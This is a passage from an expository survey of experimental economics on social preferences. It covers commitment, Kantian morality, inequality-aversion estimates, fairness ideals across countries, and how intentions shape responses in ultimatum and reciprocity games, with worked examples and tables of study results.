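Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to Ann and her γ is 2.8. In the standard game, keeping everything gives her 10 − 2.8 × 0.80 = 7.8 and an equal split gives her 7.4, so she keeps the $10. In the bully game, taking everything gives her 7.5 and leaving the money alone gives her 7.6, so she takes nothing. A person who cared only about final payoffs would choose the same division in both games.

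Krupka and Weber estimate that people will give up about $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. The figure was fairly constant across several dictator experiments, which partly meets Sobel's demand that researchers explain different games with the same parameters. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, found similar norms whether the ratings came from dictators, recipients or people with no stake in the game.

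A person's own view of what is right can differ from what others approve of. Capraro and colleagues imagine a vegan who knows that most people approve of eating steak, but pays twice as much for a vegan meal. Some theorists therefore replace N with each person's own moral judgement, or include both. The coordination game is designed to measure only the shared norm and doesn't explain how that norm arose.

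### Sympathy and commitment

The vegan would gain $5 by abandoning her principles. Sen (1977) argues in *Rational Fools* that economists have trouble describing this kind of choice. He distinguishes two departures from narrow self-interest. Ann acts from sympathy if Ben's suffering makes her own life worse, so that helping him also helps her. She acts from commitment if she helps because she thinks she should, even though she would be better off doing nothing.

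Suppose Ann could forget Ben by turning off the news. That would end the distress that moves her to help if she acts from sympathy, but she would still have a reason to help if she acts from commitment, because that reason doesn't depend on her distress.

A utility function can easily include sympathy by letting Ann's welfare rise with Ben's. But when Ann acts from commitment, she may choose something other than what is best for her. Sen objects that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what she should do and actual choices, and he writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

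He proposes adding metarankings, or rankings of rankings. Ann may have one ranking based on her own welfare, which puts keeping $10 first, and another based on duty, which puts sharing it first. Her metaranking can place the duty ranking above the welfare ranking even if she sometimes keeps the money. A metaranking can therefore describe someone who acts selfishly but wishes she were less selfish.

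According to *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, Sen thinks commitment casts doubt on whether economic behaviour can be represented as utility maximisation at all. This conclusion goes too far if utility only ranks the options a person would choose, since committed choices can be consistent too. His argument is stronger against economists who treat every choice as evidence of what makes the chooser better off.

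### What if everyone did the same?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, give one kind of duty a formula. They start from Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Let π(x, y) be Ann's material payoff when she does x and her partner does y. Her utility is

U(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The last term is what she would get if her partner acted as she does. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she does what would work best if everyone did it, whatever her partner does.

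In Alger and Weibull's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Players can also choose a probability of cooperating.

1. Suppose everyone defects, and Ann considers cooperating 1 per cent of the time. This costs her 0.01 on average, because she occasionally gets 2 instead of 3. If her partner did the same, she would also occasionally get 7 instead of 3, and would gain about 0.03 overall. She makes the change if 0.03κ is more than 0.01(1 − κ), which means a κ above ¼.
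2. Suppose everyone cooperates, and Ann considers defecting 1 per cent of the time. This earns her 0.02. If her partner did the same, she would lose about 0.01 overall. She continues to cooperate if 0.01κ is at least 0.02(1 − κ), which means a κ of at least ⅔.

When both players have the same κ, they therefore always defect if κ is at most ¼ and always cooperate if it is at least ⅔. In between, each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is ⅔ when κ is ½.

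Alger and Weibull also offer an evolutionary argument for such preferences. They suppose that people can't see each other's preferences, and that types who earn higher payoffs become more common. If people meet only at random, members of a rare new type almost never meet each other, so selfishness can survive. But people often deal with relatives or neighbours who are like them. Among siblings, a person with a rare inherited trait has an even chance of meeting another who has it, so meeting someone who behaves as she does gets half the weight in her expected payoff. A κ of ½ puts the same weight on the imagined case, and newcomers can't do better than a population with this κ.

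*Homo Moralis* presents this result as general, but *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a way to repair the result. The result also fails if players can use mixed equilibria, in which they choose at random. Any stable preference then leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The evolutionary case for this kind of morality is therefore less secure than the simple formula suggests.

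The same formula gives the expected payoff of a selfish person who believes her partner will copy her with probability κ, so it doesn't have to describe morality. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, list this kind of belief as a possible interpretation, along with "magical thinking", the belief that one's own choice influences what others choose.

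Asking what would happen if everyone did the same also gives little reason to share money. Suppose Ann is equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient. If every dictator gives $5 out of $10, she gets $5 in either role. If every dictator gives nothing, she gets $10 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages $5. This reasoning favours sharing only if an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less.

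It also doesn't explain why people reject low offers. Someone who rejects offers as low as those she makes would get nothing if she met a person like herself. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore add κ to the Fehr–Schmidt model. In the combined model, people reject positive offers only if they dislike getting less than the other person. Among those who dislike it only mildly, more moral people reject more offers.

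### When the description matters

Capraro and colleagues argue that the way someone describes a choice can affect what people prefer. In the trade-off game, a person chooses between equal payoffs for three people and a larger but unequal total. People are more likely to choose the larger total when the experimenter calls it "more generous", and the equal payoffs when those are called "more fair". Responders in the ultimatum game turn down more offers when the option is described as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is described as "reducing the proposer's payoff".

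Changing the name of a prisoner's dilemma could affect how people play by changing what they expect of each other. That explanation doesn't work for the trade-off game, because only one person makes a choice.

Adam Bjorndahl, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass built a formal theory that allows for such effects. The theorist lists the sentences that matter to a person, such as "Alice defects" or "Bob expects Alice to defect". A situation is a complete and consistent description in those terms, and the utility function assigns a number to each situation. Ordinary game theory is the special case in which the sentences mention only what each player does.

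The sentences can also be vague. A shopper may know that $59.99 and $60 are almost the same but value them differently because she thinks of one as "under $60", so a very small change in price can alter her choice.

Such jumps can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Alice also resents low expectations, so she loses 6 if she defects when Bob was sure she would. If he is sure, defecting gives her at most −1 and cooperating gives her at least 0, so she cooperates. If he has any doubt, she defects. Bob's expectation is wrong in both cases, so there is no equilibrium.

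Capraro and colleagues see the move to language-based preferences as a major change in economics. Evidence that wording affects choices supports this general kind of theory. The theory becomes testable when researchers measure the value people put on each description separately from their choices, as Krupka and Weber do for norms. Capraro and colleagues suggest that computer analysis of the emotional tone of words could help with this measurement.

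### Predictions that payoffs alone cannot give

Each of these views makes at least one prediction that differs from those of models based only on how much each person ends up with.

| View | Situation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | A tax pays for help that Ann would have given | Her gift falls by less than the tax |
| Image | Chance sometimes overrides the dictator and gives the recipient $1 | More dictators choose to give exactly $1 |
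| Social norms | A dictator with $10 can leave with $9 before the recipient hears of the game | Some who would have shared will leave |
| Moral duty | A lie would earn both players more | Some people tell the truth |
| Language | The experimenter renames the options | Choices change |

In the second case, a dictator who gives $1 can let the recipient blame chance. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim predicted this behavior and found it. In the third, a dictator who cares only about payoffs should never leave, because she could keep $10 by staying and giving nothing. Krupka and Weber's raters considered leaving much less inappropriate than staying and keeping everything.

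Concern for image also predicts that some dictators will leave, since a recipient who never hears of the game can't think badly of them. To separate the two motives, an experimenter would have to change what the recipient learns without changing how appropriate leaving seems.

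## Which distributions people prefer, and how much people differ

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, someone who has less than another person wants that person to have less, whereas in the Charness–Rabin model she wants him to have more, because that raises the total. Charness and Rabin compared the two ideas using 29 games and allocation tasks with about 220 undergraduates. In one task, students could give themselves and another person 400 each, or take 400 and let the other person have 750. An inequality-averse student should choose the equal payoffs, since she gets 400 either way, but 69 per cent of students let the other person have 750.

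That doesn't make them generous, because a selfish student has no reason to prefer either option (Fehr and Charness 2024). Half the students would give up 25 to raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750. This is better evidence of concern for the total, and it requires a σ of at least 1/15, or about 0.07.

An experiment with three people can separate a wish for a larger total from a wish to help whoever has least. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel ran one in 2004 with about 380 economics and business students. The person choosing received the same amount in every option, so she had no selfish reason to prefer one. For example, Ann might get $8 whatever she chooses for Ben and Cara.

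| Option | Ben | Cara | Total, with Ann's $8 | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $2 | $30 | Someone who wants the largest total |
| 2 | $16 | $5 | $29 | Someone who wants to help the worst-off |
| 3 | $10 | $4 | $22 | Someone who is inequality-averse |

The Fehr–Schmidt and Bolton–Ockenfels models predict that people will choose the third option, even though it leaves Ben and Cara poorer than the second. Engelmann and Strobel found that the total payoff and the worst-off person's payoff both mattered a good deal to people's choices, while inequality aversion seemed to have no significant effect.

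Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt replied in 2006 that economics students are unusual. In their experiments, most economics and business students preferred the larger total to equality, while most junior bank employees and students of other subjects preferred equality. Fehr and Charness take this as a reason not to generalise from Engelmann and Strobel's result. It is a good reason, but the experiments only partly support inequality aversion, because a more equal option often also gives more to whoever has least.

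### Measuring a person's two weights

A single choice only sets a limit on a weight. To find its size, researchers have to vary what it costs to help or hurt the other person. Suppose Ann can always choose $10 each, and the alternative gives Ben $16. If she accepts the alternative only when she gets at least $11 herself, then at $11 she is roughly indifferent:

11(1 − σ) + 16σ = 10, so σ = −0.2.

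If she would accept it for as little as $9, her σ is 1/7, or about 0.14. A second list of choices puts her ahead. Now the alternative leaves Ben with $4, and she accepts it only if she gets at least $13:

13(1 − ρ) + 4ρ = 10, so ρ = ⅓.

Rudolf Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test, published in 2015, uses lists of this kind and sorts people into the selfish, altruistic, spiteful and inequality-averse types by the signs of their two weights. If one weight is zero, the test classifies the person as altruistic or spiteful by the sign of the other.

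An ordinary dictator game can't sort people in this way. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) explains that when the sum is fixed, every dollar a dictator gives away helps the recipient and narrows the gap between them, so giving could reflect either altruism or a dislike of inequality. The game also fails to identify people who would help if it were cheaper. Someone who won't give up $1 so that a stranger gets $1 may still give it up if the stranger gets $5.

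### Students and everyone else

Fehr and Charness collected results from Kerschbamer's test in five student samples from Austria, Germany and Poland, and in broad population samples from Denmark, Germany and the United States.

| Type | Student samples | Broad samples |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

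The ranges don't overlap for either selfishness or inequality aversion. Inequality aversion is rare among students, which helps explain why Charness and Rabin, who studied students, found so little of it.

Fehr and Charness also conclude that altruism is more common among students, with an average of 37 per cent against 19 per cent in the broad samples. That comparison is weaker because the lower figure comes mostly from a German panel that took the test twice and had few altruists both times. In Denmark, 47 per cent of the broad sample were altruists, more than in three of the five student samples.

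Kerschbamer's test fixes the four types in advance. Other researchers have used an algorithm that groups people who make similar choices and determines the number of groups from the data. The algorithm produced the same three groups in one Danish and two Swiss samples.

| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Mostly selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 3,691 people | 30.2% | 37.3% | 32.5% |
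| Switzerland 2017, 816 people | 34.4% | 50.8% | 14.8% |
| Switzerland 2020, 916 people | 30.5% | 45.5% | 24.0% |

Spiteful people were too few and too different from one another to form their own group, so the algorithm placed them with the selfish or the inequality-averse.

The studies agree more on the three groups than on the share of people in each. In Denmark, Kerschbamer's test classed 20 per cent of people as selfish, while the clustering study put nearly a third in the mostly selfish group. This may be partly because many people care about others only a little. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) also estimated three types. In one set of their estimates, reported in Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) and converted to the notation used here, σ was 0.159 for about 40 per cent of people, 0.065 for 47 per cent and −0.437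 for 12 per cent. When behind, someone with a σ of 0.065 will give up $1 only if the other person gains more than $14. She would look selfish in any experiment where the other person gained less than that for each dollar she gave up, even though she cares about others a little.

### The average weights

Nunnari and Pozzi combined all the estimates they could find of the two Fehr–Schmidt parameters, σ and ρ. Their December 2022 version covers 289 estimates from 40 articles and reports an average σ of −0.467 (95 per cent interval −0.642 to −0.302) and an average ρ of 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). Fehr and Charness report newer averages of −0.533 for σ and 0.326 for ρ, based on 297 estimates from 41 articles. Their standard errors imply intervals of roughly −0.75 to −0.32 and 0.26 to 0.40.

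The average for ρ has barely changed, but the average for σ has become more negative as the collection has grown. In July 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) put the average for σ at −0.426. This average also depends heavily on whether the estimates come from dictator games or from strategic games, such as the ultimatum game, in which each player's earnings depend on what the other does.

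| Experiments | Average σ | Average ρ | When behind, gives up $1 if the other loses at least | When ahead, gives up $1 if the other gains at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator games | −0.266 | 0.387 | $4.76 | $1.58 |
| Strategic games | −0.727 | 0.214 | $2.38 | $3.67 |

People are more hostile when behind, and less generous when ahead, in strategic games than in dictator games. Nunnari and Pozzi think that σ in strategic games measures reciprocity as well as a concern for equality. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 may be punishing the proposer, but a formula with only two weights would count this as a dislike of being behind. Dictator games are therefore the better guide to how people want money divided.

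Even there, the evidence that σ is negative is weaker than the evidence that ρ is positive. Half of the separate estimates of σ from individual choices are 0.07 or higher, which means that people valued the other person's payoff even when they were behind. The average is negative because some estimates are strongly negative and because the averaging method gives less weight to articles that report many estimates.

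Selective publication could also distort the averages. Imprecise estimates are more common on one side of the average than on the other, as one would expect if researchers had left some results unpublished. Correcting for this moves σ to −0.34 and ρ to 0.40, so neither effect disappears. Nunnari and Pozzi point out that the imbalance could instead result from many experiments being unable to measure extreme values. In an ultimatum game, for instance, a responder who is glad that the proposer has more accepts every offer, just as a selfish responder does, so the researcher records her σ as zero.

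The meta-analysis finds no significant difference between students and other people, which seems to contradict the shares of each type. But only 11 of its 42 studies recruited anyone other than students, and very different mixes of people can have similar average weights. For example, Bruhin and his colleagues' three values of σ average 0.04, which is close to selfishness, even though one person in eight would pay to hurt someone who had more.

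Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. In 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates, the dislike of being ahead was at least as strong as the dislike of being behind. Stanley and colleagues found the same reversal with a more flexible method. Their participants repeatedly chose between two divisions, with each payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared 526 possible utility functions. The best one had separate terms for the other person's payoff and for inequality. Most participants put positive weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own, and they disliked being ahead more than being behind. When they predicted other people's choices, though, they at first expected others to mind being behind more.

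### Whether the weights predict other choices

If σ and ρ describe a lasting trait, a person's weights should be similar next year and should help to predict what she does in other games. In the German panel, 65 per cent of members were inequality-averse and 5 per cent were selfish in 2016, compared with 68 and 8 per cent in 2018. The mix of types was therefore stable, but many individuals could still have changed type. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk tested the same people twice, some months apart, and found that their three types were stable. Knowing a person's type also helped to predict her behaviour in other games.

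Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) tested the Fehr–Schmidt model more stringently by estimating each person's α from an ultimatum game and β from a dictator game, then using them to predict what the same person would do in a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The averages were 1.18 for α and 0.47 for β. The model predicted the behaviour of the whole group fairly well, but that of individuals less well. If α in the ultimatum game partly measures anger at a stingy proposer, there is little reason to expect it to predict behaviour in a game where nobody has made an offer.

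Dislike of being ahead seems to predict behavior in other experiments better. In experiments spread over more than a year, Morten Hedegaard and colleagues (2021) found that Danes who were generous when ahead also contributed more to a public good and were more often trustworthy.

In 2010, Binmore and Shaked disputed a different kind of prediction with Fehr and Schmidt. Fehr and Schmidt had chosen their distribution of α and β to match ultimatum experiments and then used it to explain other games. Binmore and Shaked argued that Fehr and Schmidt had fitted the parameters too loosely for this success to count as a test of the theory, and Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism.

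In Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, the average α is 0.85. β is 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.25 for another 30 per cent and 0.6 for the rest, an average of 0.315. The newest estimates average 0.533 for α and 0.326 for β. Fehr and Schmidt were thus almost exactly right about β, but their α was too high, though not by much for strategic games.

That is a good result for parameters based on so little evidence, but it doesn't fully answer Binmore and Shaked. The model's predictions depend on how many people have each combination of α and β, which a distribution can get wrong even if its averages are right. Estimates also vary widely. Nunnari and Pozzi cite a review by Eckel and Gintis of four other studies, in which the average α ranged from 0.31 to 1.89 and the average β from −0.27 to 0.80. A theorist who could choose new values from those ranges for each game could nearly always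 fit the results.

### Merit and luck

In all these experiments, participants receive money they did not earn. Fehr and Schmidt called the attitude they modelled "inequity aversion" rather than "inequality aversion" because an unequal division isn't always unfair. They used equality as the standard of fairness only because the participants entered the laboratory as equals and got their roles by chance.

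People depart from equality when someone has earned more. In 1973 Gerold Mikula had pairs of Austrian army recruits earn money together, then had one member of each pair divide it. Better performers who had done 62.5 per cent of the work took an average of 54.5 per cent of the money. When the weaker performers decided, they took an average of 42.7 per cent after doing 37.5 per cent of the work. On average, both groups chose a split between an equal one and one proportional to the work.

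Many early experiments of this type deceived participants about their partners or their results, but later ones without deception also found that earning matters. Dictators keep more if they produced the money themselves or won their role in a quiz. They also give more when the recipient earned the money, which suggests that earning is not just an excuse for greed. In an experiment by James Konow in 2000, pairs prepared letters, and dictators moved the division closer to each person's share of the output.

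Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2007) studied what people think counts as earning money. Each participant chose how much to invest and was randomly assigned a return of either two or four times that amount. One member of each pair then divided the pair's combined proceeds. Suppose Ann invests $30 at the low return and produces $60, while Ben invests $20 at the high return and produces $80, so they have $140 to divide.

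| Fairness ideal | Principle | Ann's fair share | Ben's fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Divide the proceeds equally | $70 | $70 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Divide in proportion to investment | $84 | $56 |
| Libertarian | Each keeps what he or she produced | $60 | $80 |

The liberal egalitarian, whom later studies call a meritocrat, rewards Ann for investing more and ignores Ben's luck. The libertarian lets Ben keep the benefit of his luck. A Fehr–Schmidt player who wanted Ann and Ben to end up with equal amounts would give Ann $75 and Ben $65, since Ann invested $10 more. Inequality aversion therefore includes some reward for merit, because it subtracts what each person invested from their payoff.

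Cappelen and colleagues assumed that people weigh their own ideal against self-interest:

U = y − γ(y − F)²/(2X),

where y is what the dictator keeps, F is what she considers her fair share, X is the total and γ is how much she cares about fairness. As she takes more than F, each extra dollar feels worse than the last. She stops at

y = F + X/γ.

A dictator with a γ of 7 takes $20 more than she believes is fair. An estimated 43.5 per cent of participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. In a second study, with Norwegian and German students, the shares were 22.5, 42.5 and 35 per cent.

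Both sets of figures assume that everybody holds one of the three ideals. Fehr and Charness consider this a strong assumption, and newer work supports their doubts. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that most people take intermediate positions and fewer are strictly egalitarian or libertarian. *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and Somerville, 2026) found that 44 per cent of MBA students fit none of the three groups.

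### Luck and merit in 60 countries

Students may believe in merit more than other people do, because they spend years in institutions that test them and reward effort. Pamela Jakiela (2015) compared American students with Kenyan villagers. The students took less from recipients who had worked for their money than from those who had won it by rolling a die, while the villagers took slightly more from those who had worked.

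Ingvild Almås and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, *Fairness Across the World*, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants were spectators who could move money between two workers, one with $6 and the other with nothing, without affecting their own pay. In one version a lottery had decided who got the $6, and in another the more productive worker had received it. A third version also used the lottery, but the richer worker lost $2 for every $1 the poorer one gained, so making the workers equal left them with $2 each instead of $3.

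The researchers measured the remaining inequality with a Gini coefficient, which here is 0 when incomes are equal and 1 when one worker has everything. On average, spectators left the coefficient 0.26 higher when the inequality came from productivity than when it came from luck. Making redistribution wasteful raised it by only 0.05 on average, and by less than 0.20 in every country.

This bears on the dispute between Charness and Rabin on one side and Fehr and Schmidt on the other. If people mainly wanted a larger total, they should have redistributed much less when a third of the money would disappear. MBA students react more strongly to such a loss, as Fehr, Naef and Schmidt's argument about economists would suggest. In the experiment by Preuss and colleagues, the cost of redistribution raised the inequality these students accepted by 20 points.

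Countries differed mostly in how people treated luck. In India and China, almost 75 per cent were libertarians who accepted inequality from a lottery, and hardly anyone was a meritocrat. In Canada, Australia and Norway, 10 to 15 per cent were libertarians and close to half were meritocrats. In most countries, about 20 to 30 per cent were strict egalitarians. Almås says in AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* that the meritocratic view is most common in countries that are democratic, richer, more equal and more individualistic. An earlier review, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), reports that richer people within a country also tend to be more meritocratic.

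Spectators in this experiment knew exactly what had caused the inequality. In ordinary life, luck also affects how hard people try. A worker who faces discrimination has less to gain from effort, so her low output is partly due to bad luck. Peter Andre (2022) and others have found that most people ignore this. Even when they learn that disadvantaged workers would have done much better with equal opportunities, they judge merit by what each worker actually did.

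### Why not sharing need not mean not caring

Because people can have different ideals of fairness, keeping all the money doesn't prove that someone is selfish. Suppose Ann earns $10 by working, Ben does nothing, and Ann decides how to divide the money. If she believes that people should keep what they earn, she will give Ben nothing however much she cares about fairness. A selfish person would do the same. To distinguish the two motives, an experimenter could let Ann divide $10 that Ben had earned.

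The same problem affects estimates of how much people care. Suppose Ben divides the $140 from the earlier example and keeps $100. He could be a libertarian with a γ of 7 who has taken $20 more than the $80 he considers fair, or a strict egalitarian with a γ of about 4.7 who has taken $30 more than the $70 he considers fair. To tell which he is, researchers need several choices from him, with different investments and returns.

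This matters less for the ordinary dictator game, where neither person has earned anything. In a Swiss study by Fehr, Thomas Epper and Julien Senn (2023), people who behaved selfishly with unearned money also behaved very selfishly when somebody had earned it. Most of them were therefore not meritocrats who would share once somebody had earned the money. Among the altruists, 70 per cent gave more to the better performer in at least some cases, and the other 30 per cent always divided the money equally. Among the inequality-averse, the figures were 60 and 40 per cent.

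Spectator experiments have the opposite weakness. Dividing other people's money costs the spectator nothing, so a selfish person can express a fairness ideal that she would abandon if her own money were at stake. Some of the meritocrats in the 60-country study may be such people.

The Swiss result also may not apply everywhere. A dictator gets her role by luck, and in a country where most people think lottery winners may keep their prizes, she may think she is entitled to the money. An Indian or Chinese dictator who keeps the whole $10 could be following the same rule she would apply to two strangers.

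## Whether intentions and expectations matter beyond outcomes

In a dictator game, the dictator can't repay kindness because the recipient has done nothing to her, so researchers test whether intentions matter by studying how people respond to someone else's choice. They keep the responder's options and payoffs the same and change only what the first mover could have done instead, or whether a person or a random device made the choice. Someone who cares only about payoffs should respond the same way in every version.

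### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used ultimatum games in which the proposer had only two options. One was always to keep 8 points and offer the responder 2, while the other varied from game to game.

| Proposer's alternative to 8–2 | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 8–2 again, so no real choice | 18% |
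| 10–0 | 9% |

The responder has the same options in every version, as in Sobel's similar example, so someone who cares only about final payoffs must give the same answer each time. For instance, a Fehr–Schmidt responder rejects 8–2 if her α is above one third, whatever else the proposer could have offered. If responders care only about final payoffs, the rejection rate should be the same in all three rows.

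The 18 per cent of responders who rejected when the proposer had no choice must have disliked the division itself, unless they made a mistake, because there was no bad choice to punish. Theories based purely on intentions, such as Rabin's, predict no rejections in this case, so they are incomplete too. If 18 per cent of responders reject because of the payoffs, the other 26 percentage points of the 44 per cent rejection rate arise because the proposer passed up an equal split.

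Bolton and Ockenfels answered that people may judge an offer against the most equal division available. An 8–2 split is unfair if the proposer could have chosen 5–5, but it is the fairest option if his only alternative is 10–0. On this explanation, people need not care about intentions, but they do care about more than final payoffs.

Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, tested that reply with three players and $10. In one game, the proposer offers to split the money with the responder, and if she refuses, the third player gets $10. In the other, the proposer offers to split it between the responder and the third player, and if she refuses, the proposer gets $10. In either game, a responder offered $2 can accept, which gives $8 to one of the others, or refuse, which leaves her with nothing and gives $10 to one of the others. The possible divisions are also the same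 in both games, except that the proposer and the third player swap places.

Responders rejected low offers more often when rejection would send the money to the third person than when it would send it to the proposer. This suggests they didn't want to reward a stingy proposer, and the range of available payoffs doesn't easily explain the difference.

Another result doesn't fit a pure theory of intentions. In one version, the proposer divided the money between the responder and a third person and got nothing either way, so the only other person a refusal hurt was the third, who had made no decision. Responders still refused low offers more often in this version than when a refusal would have given the proposer $5 or $10. Some may have disliked getting less than the third person.

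### When dice make the choice

A random device has no intentions, so responses to its offers show how people react to payoffs alone. In 1995 Sally Blount compared responses to ultimatum offers from proposers, a computer that chose at random, and a neutral third person. Responders accepted lower offers from the computer than from proposers, but not from the third person, who had nothing to gain by being unfair. This suggests that they did not reject low offers only to punish greed.

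Fehr and Schmidt suspect that flaws in the experiment produced this puzzle. In two of the three treatments, participants had to decide as both proposer and responder before they learned their role. In one treatment the experimenters made up the offers, told participants that real proposers had made them, and paid everyone a flat fee.

John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser (1996) had players divide 100 chips, each worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, and varied what responders knew about the proposer's knowledge of these values. If a chip is worth 30 cents to him and 10 cents to her, an even split of the chips gives him $15 and her $5. Responders rejected unequal amounts of money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value. A proposer who was unaware of it might have thought his offer was fair.

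Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, ran a more careful test. Two players, A and B, started with 12 points each. A could give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter tripled, or take up to 6 points from B. B could then send points back, or spend up to 6 points to make A lose three times as much. In one treatment, A chose freely. In the other, the experimenter determined A's move by rolling dice in front of B, with odds that matched the choices people had made in an earlier experiment.

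Suppose A gives 6 points, leaving A with 6 and B with 30. A Fehr–Schmidt player with a β above one half sends back 12, and both end up with 18. If A takes 6 points instead, A has 18 and B has 6. Each point B spends on punishment narrows the gap by two, so a B with an α above one half spends all six and leaves both players with nothing. In both cases, the model predicts that B will respond the same way whether A or the dice chose the move.

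| B's response | A chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward after A gave 6 | 6.55 | 1.39 |
| Average loss imposed after A took 6 | 8.09 | 1.43 |
| B never rewarded or punished | 0 of 33 people | 7 of 23 people |

Most of the response therefore depended on A having made the choice. A weak response remained when dice determined the choice, which fits Falk and Fischbacher's theory, in which both outcomes and intentions matter, better than a theory based on either alone.

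The experiment may exaggerate the difference, because B had to state a response to every possible move in advance. As a referee of the paper pointed out, people may get angry at bad luck only when they experience it.

### Repaying kindness and repaying unkindness

In several other experiments, unkind intentions had a much clearer effect than kind ones. Gary Charness ran a gift exchange experiment in which either the employer or a random device set the wage. Workers worked harder for higher wages in both cases. They worked less hard for a low wage if the employer had set it than if the device had, but about equally hard for a high wage in either case, so there was little sign that they were repaying generosity.

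Theo Offerman found a similar pattern in *Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps* (2002). Either the other player or a random device determined whether the responder was helped or hurt. The responder could then give up one unit to raise or lower the other player's payoff by four.

| Choice | Responders who repaid it when a person chose | When chance chose |
|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | 83% | 17% |
| Helpful | 75% | 50% |

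The percentages correspond to 10 and 2 people out of 12 for hurtful choices, and 9 and 6 out of 12 for helpful ones. The effect of hurtful intentions is too large to be likely by chance. The effect of helpful intentions isn't statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference of 25 points.

Other studies do find that kind intentions matter. James Cox (2004) compared what trustees returned in a trust game with what people gave when the experimenter had set the same starting amounts. Trustees returned about a third more. Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith (2003) found that two thirds of people responded kindly to a kind move, but only one third did so when the first mover had been forced to make it.

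The strongest contrary evidence comes from Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels (1998). In their experiment, a first mover could give up 100 units to raise the second mover's payoff by 400, whatever the second mover did. In a control condition, the first mover had no choice and so couldn't show kindness. Second movers were slightly more generous in the control condition, although the difference wasn't significant.

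Fehr and Charness reply that participants probably didn't notice the kindness. The participants saw the payoffs in a table with two rows and six columns, and had to work out from it what the first mover had given up. This is plausible, but a defender of the theory could say the same about any experiment that found no effect. Asking participants how kind they thought the other player was would settle it, but Fehr and Charness complain that researchers rarely ask.

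Part of the asymmetry comes from the design of the experiments. In Offerman's experiment, a reward gave the other player four times what the rewarder gave up. Someone who wants to raise the players' combined payoff will reward the other player even when a roll of the dice produced the helpful outcome, so kind intentions can add less to rewards. In the 2008 experiment, rewards only moved points from one player to the other, and kind intentions had a large effect. B gave up an average of 6.55 points to reward the largest gift, but only about 2.7 to punish the largest theft, since each point B used for punishment took three from A.

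Individuals in that experiment also differed. When A chose, 40 per cent of responders both rewarded and punished, 21 per cent only rewarded, 15 per cent only punished, and the rest followed no clear pattern. A model that gives each person one parameter for reciprocity can't describe people who only reward or only punish.

There are also psychological reasons to expect a stronger response to unkindness than to kindness. Fehr and Charness suggest that losses weigh more heavily than gains, so falling short of a reference payoff hurts more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases. People may also take some kindness for granted. For example, holding a door open earns little gratitude, but letting it swing shut in someone's face causes resentment.

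Kind acts can also be harder to interpret than unkind ones. An employer may pay well only to get extra effort, as Isoni and Sugden's imagined worker suspected, but a very low wage is harder to excuse. Offerman's working paper, *Hurting hurts more than Helping helps*, offers another explanation, the self-serving bias, which is people's tendency to credit themselves when things go well and blame others when things go badly. His participants reported much stronger negative feelings when a person had hurt them than when chance had, but they felt about equally pleased whether a person or chance had helped them.

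Fehr and Charness add that it takes effort to work out what others intend, and that many non-Western societies give intentions less weight than Western societies do when judging harm. This could explain why intentions matter less in some places. It doesn't by itself explain the asymmetry between kind and unkind intentions, because unkind intentions take effort to read too.

### How much intentions matter in a whole population

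Most of these experiments used students. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2007), in *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations*, ran ultimatum games for €10 with a representative sample of Dutch adults. In one treatment proposers chose the offers, and in the other a computer drew them at random. The 579 responders said whether they would accept each of eight possible offers, none of which was an equal split.

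| Offer to responder | Accepted when a proposer chose | Accepted when the computer chose |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 5% | 19% |
| €1.50 | 16% | 32% |
| €3 | 32% | 49% |
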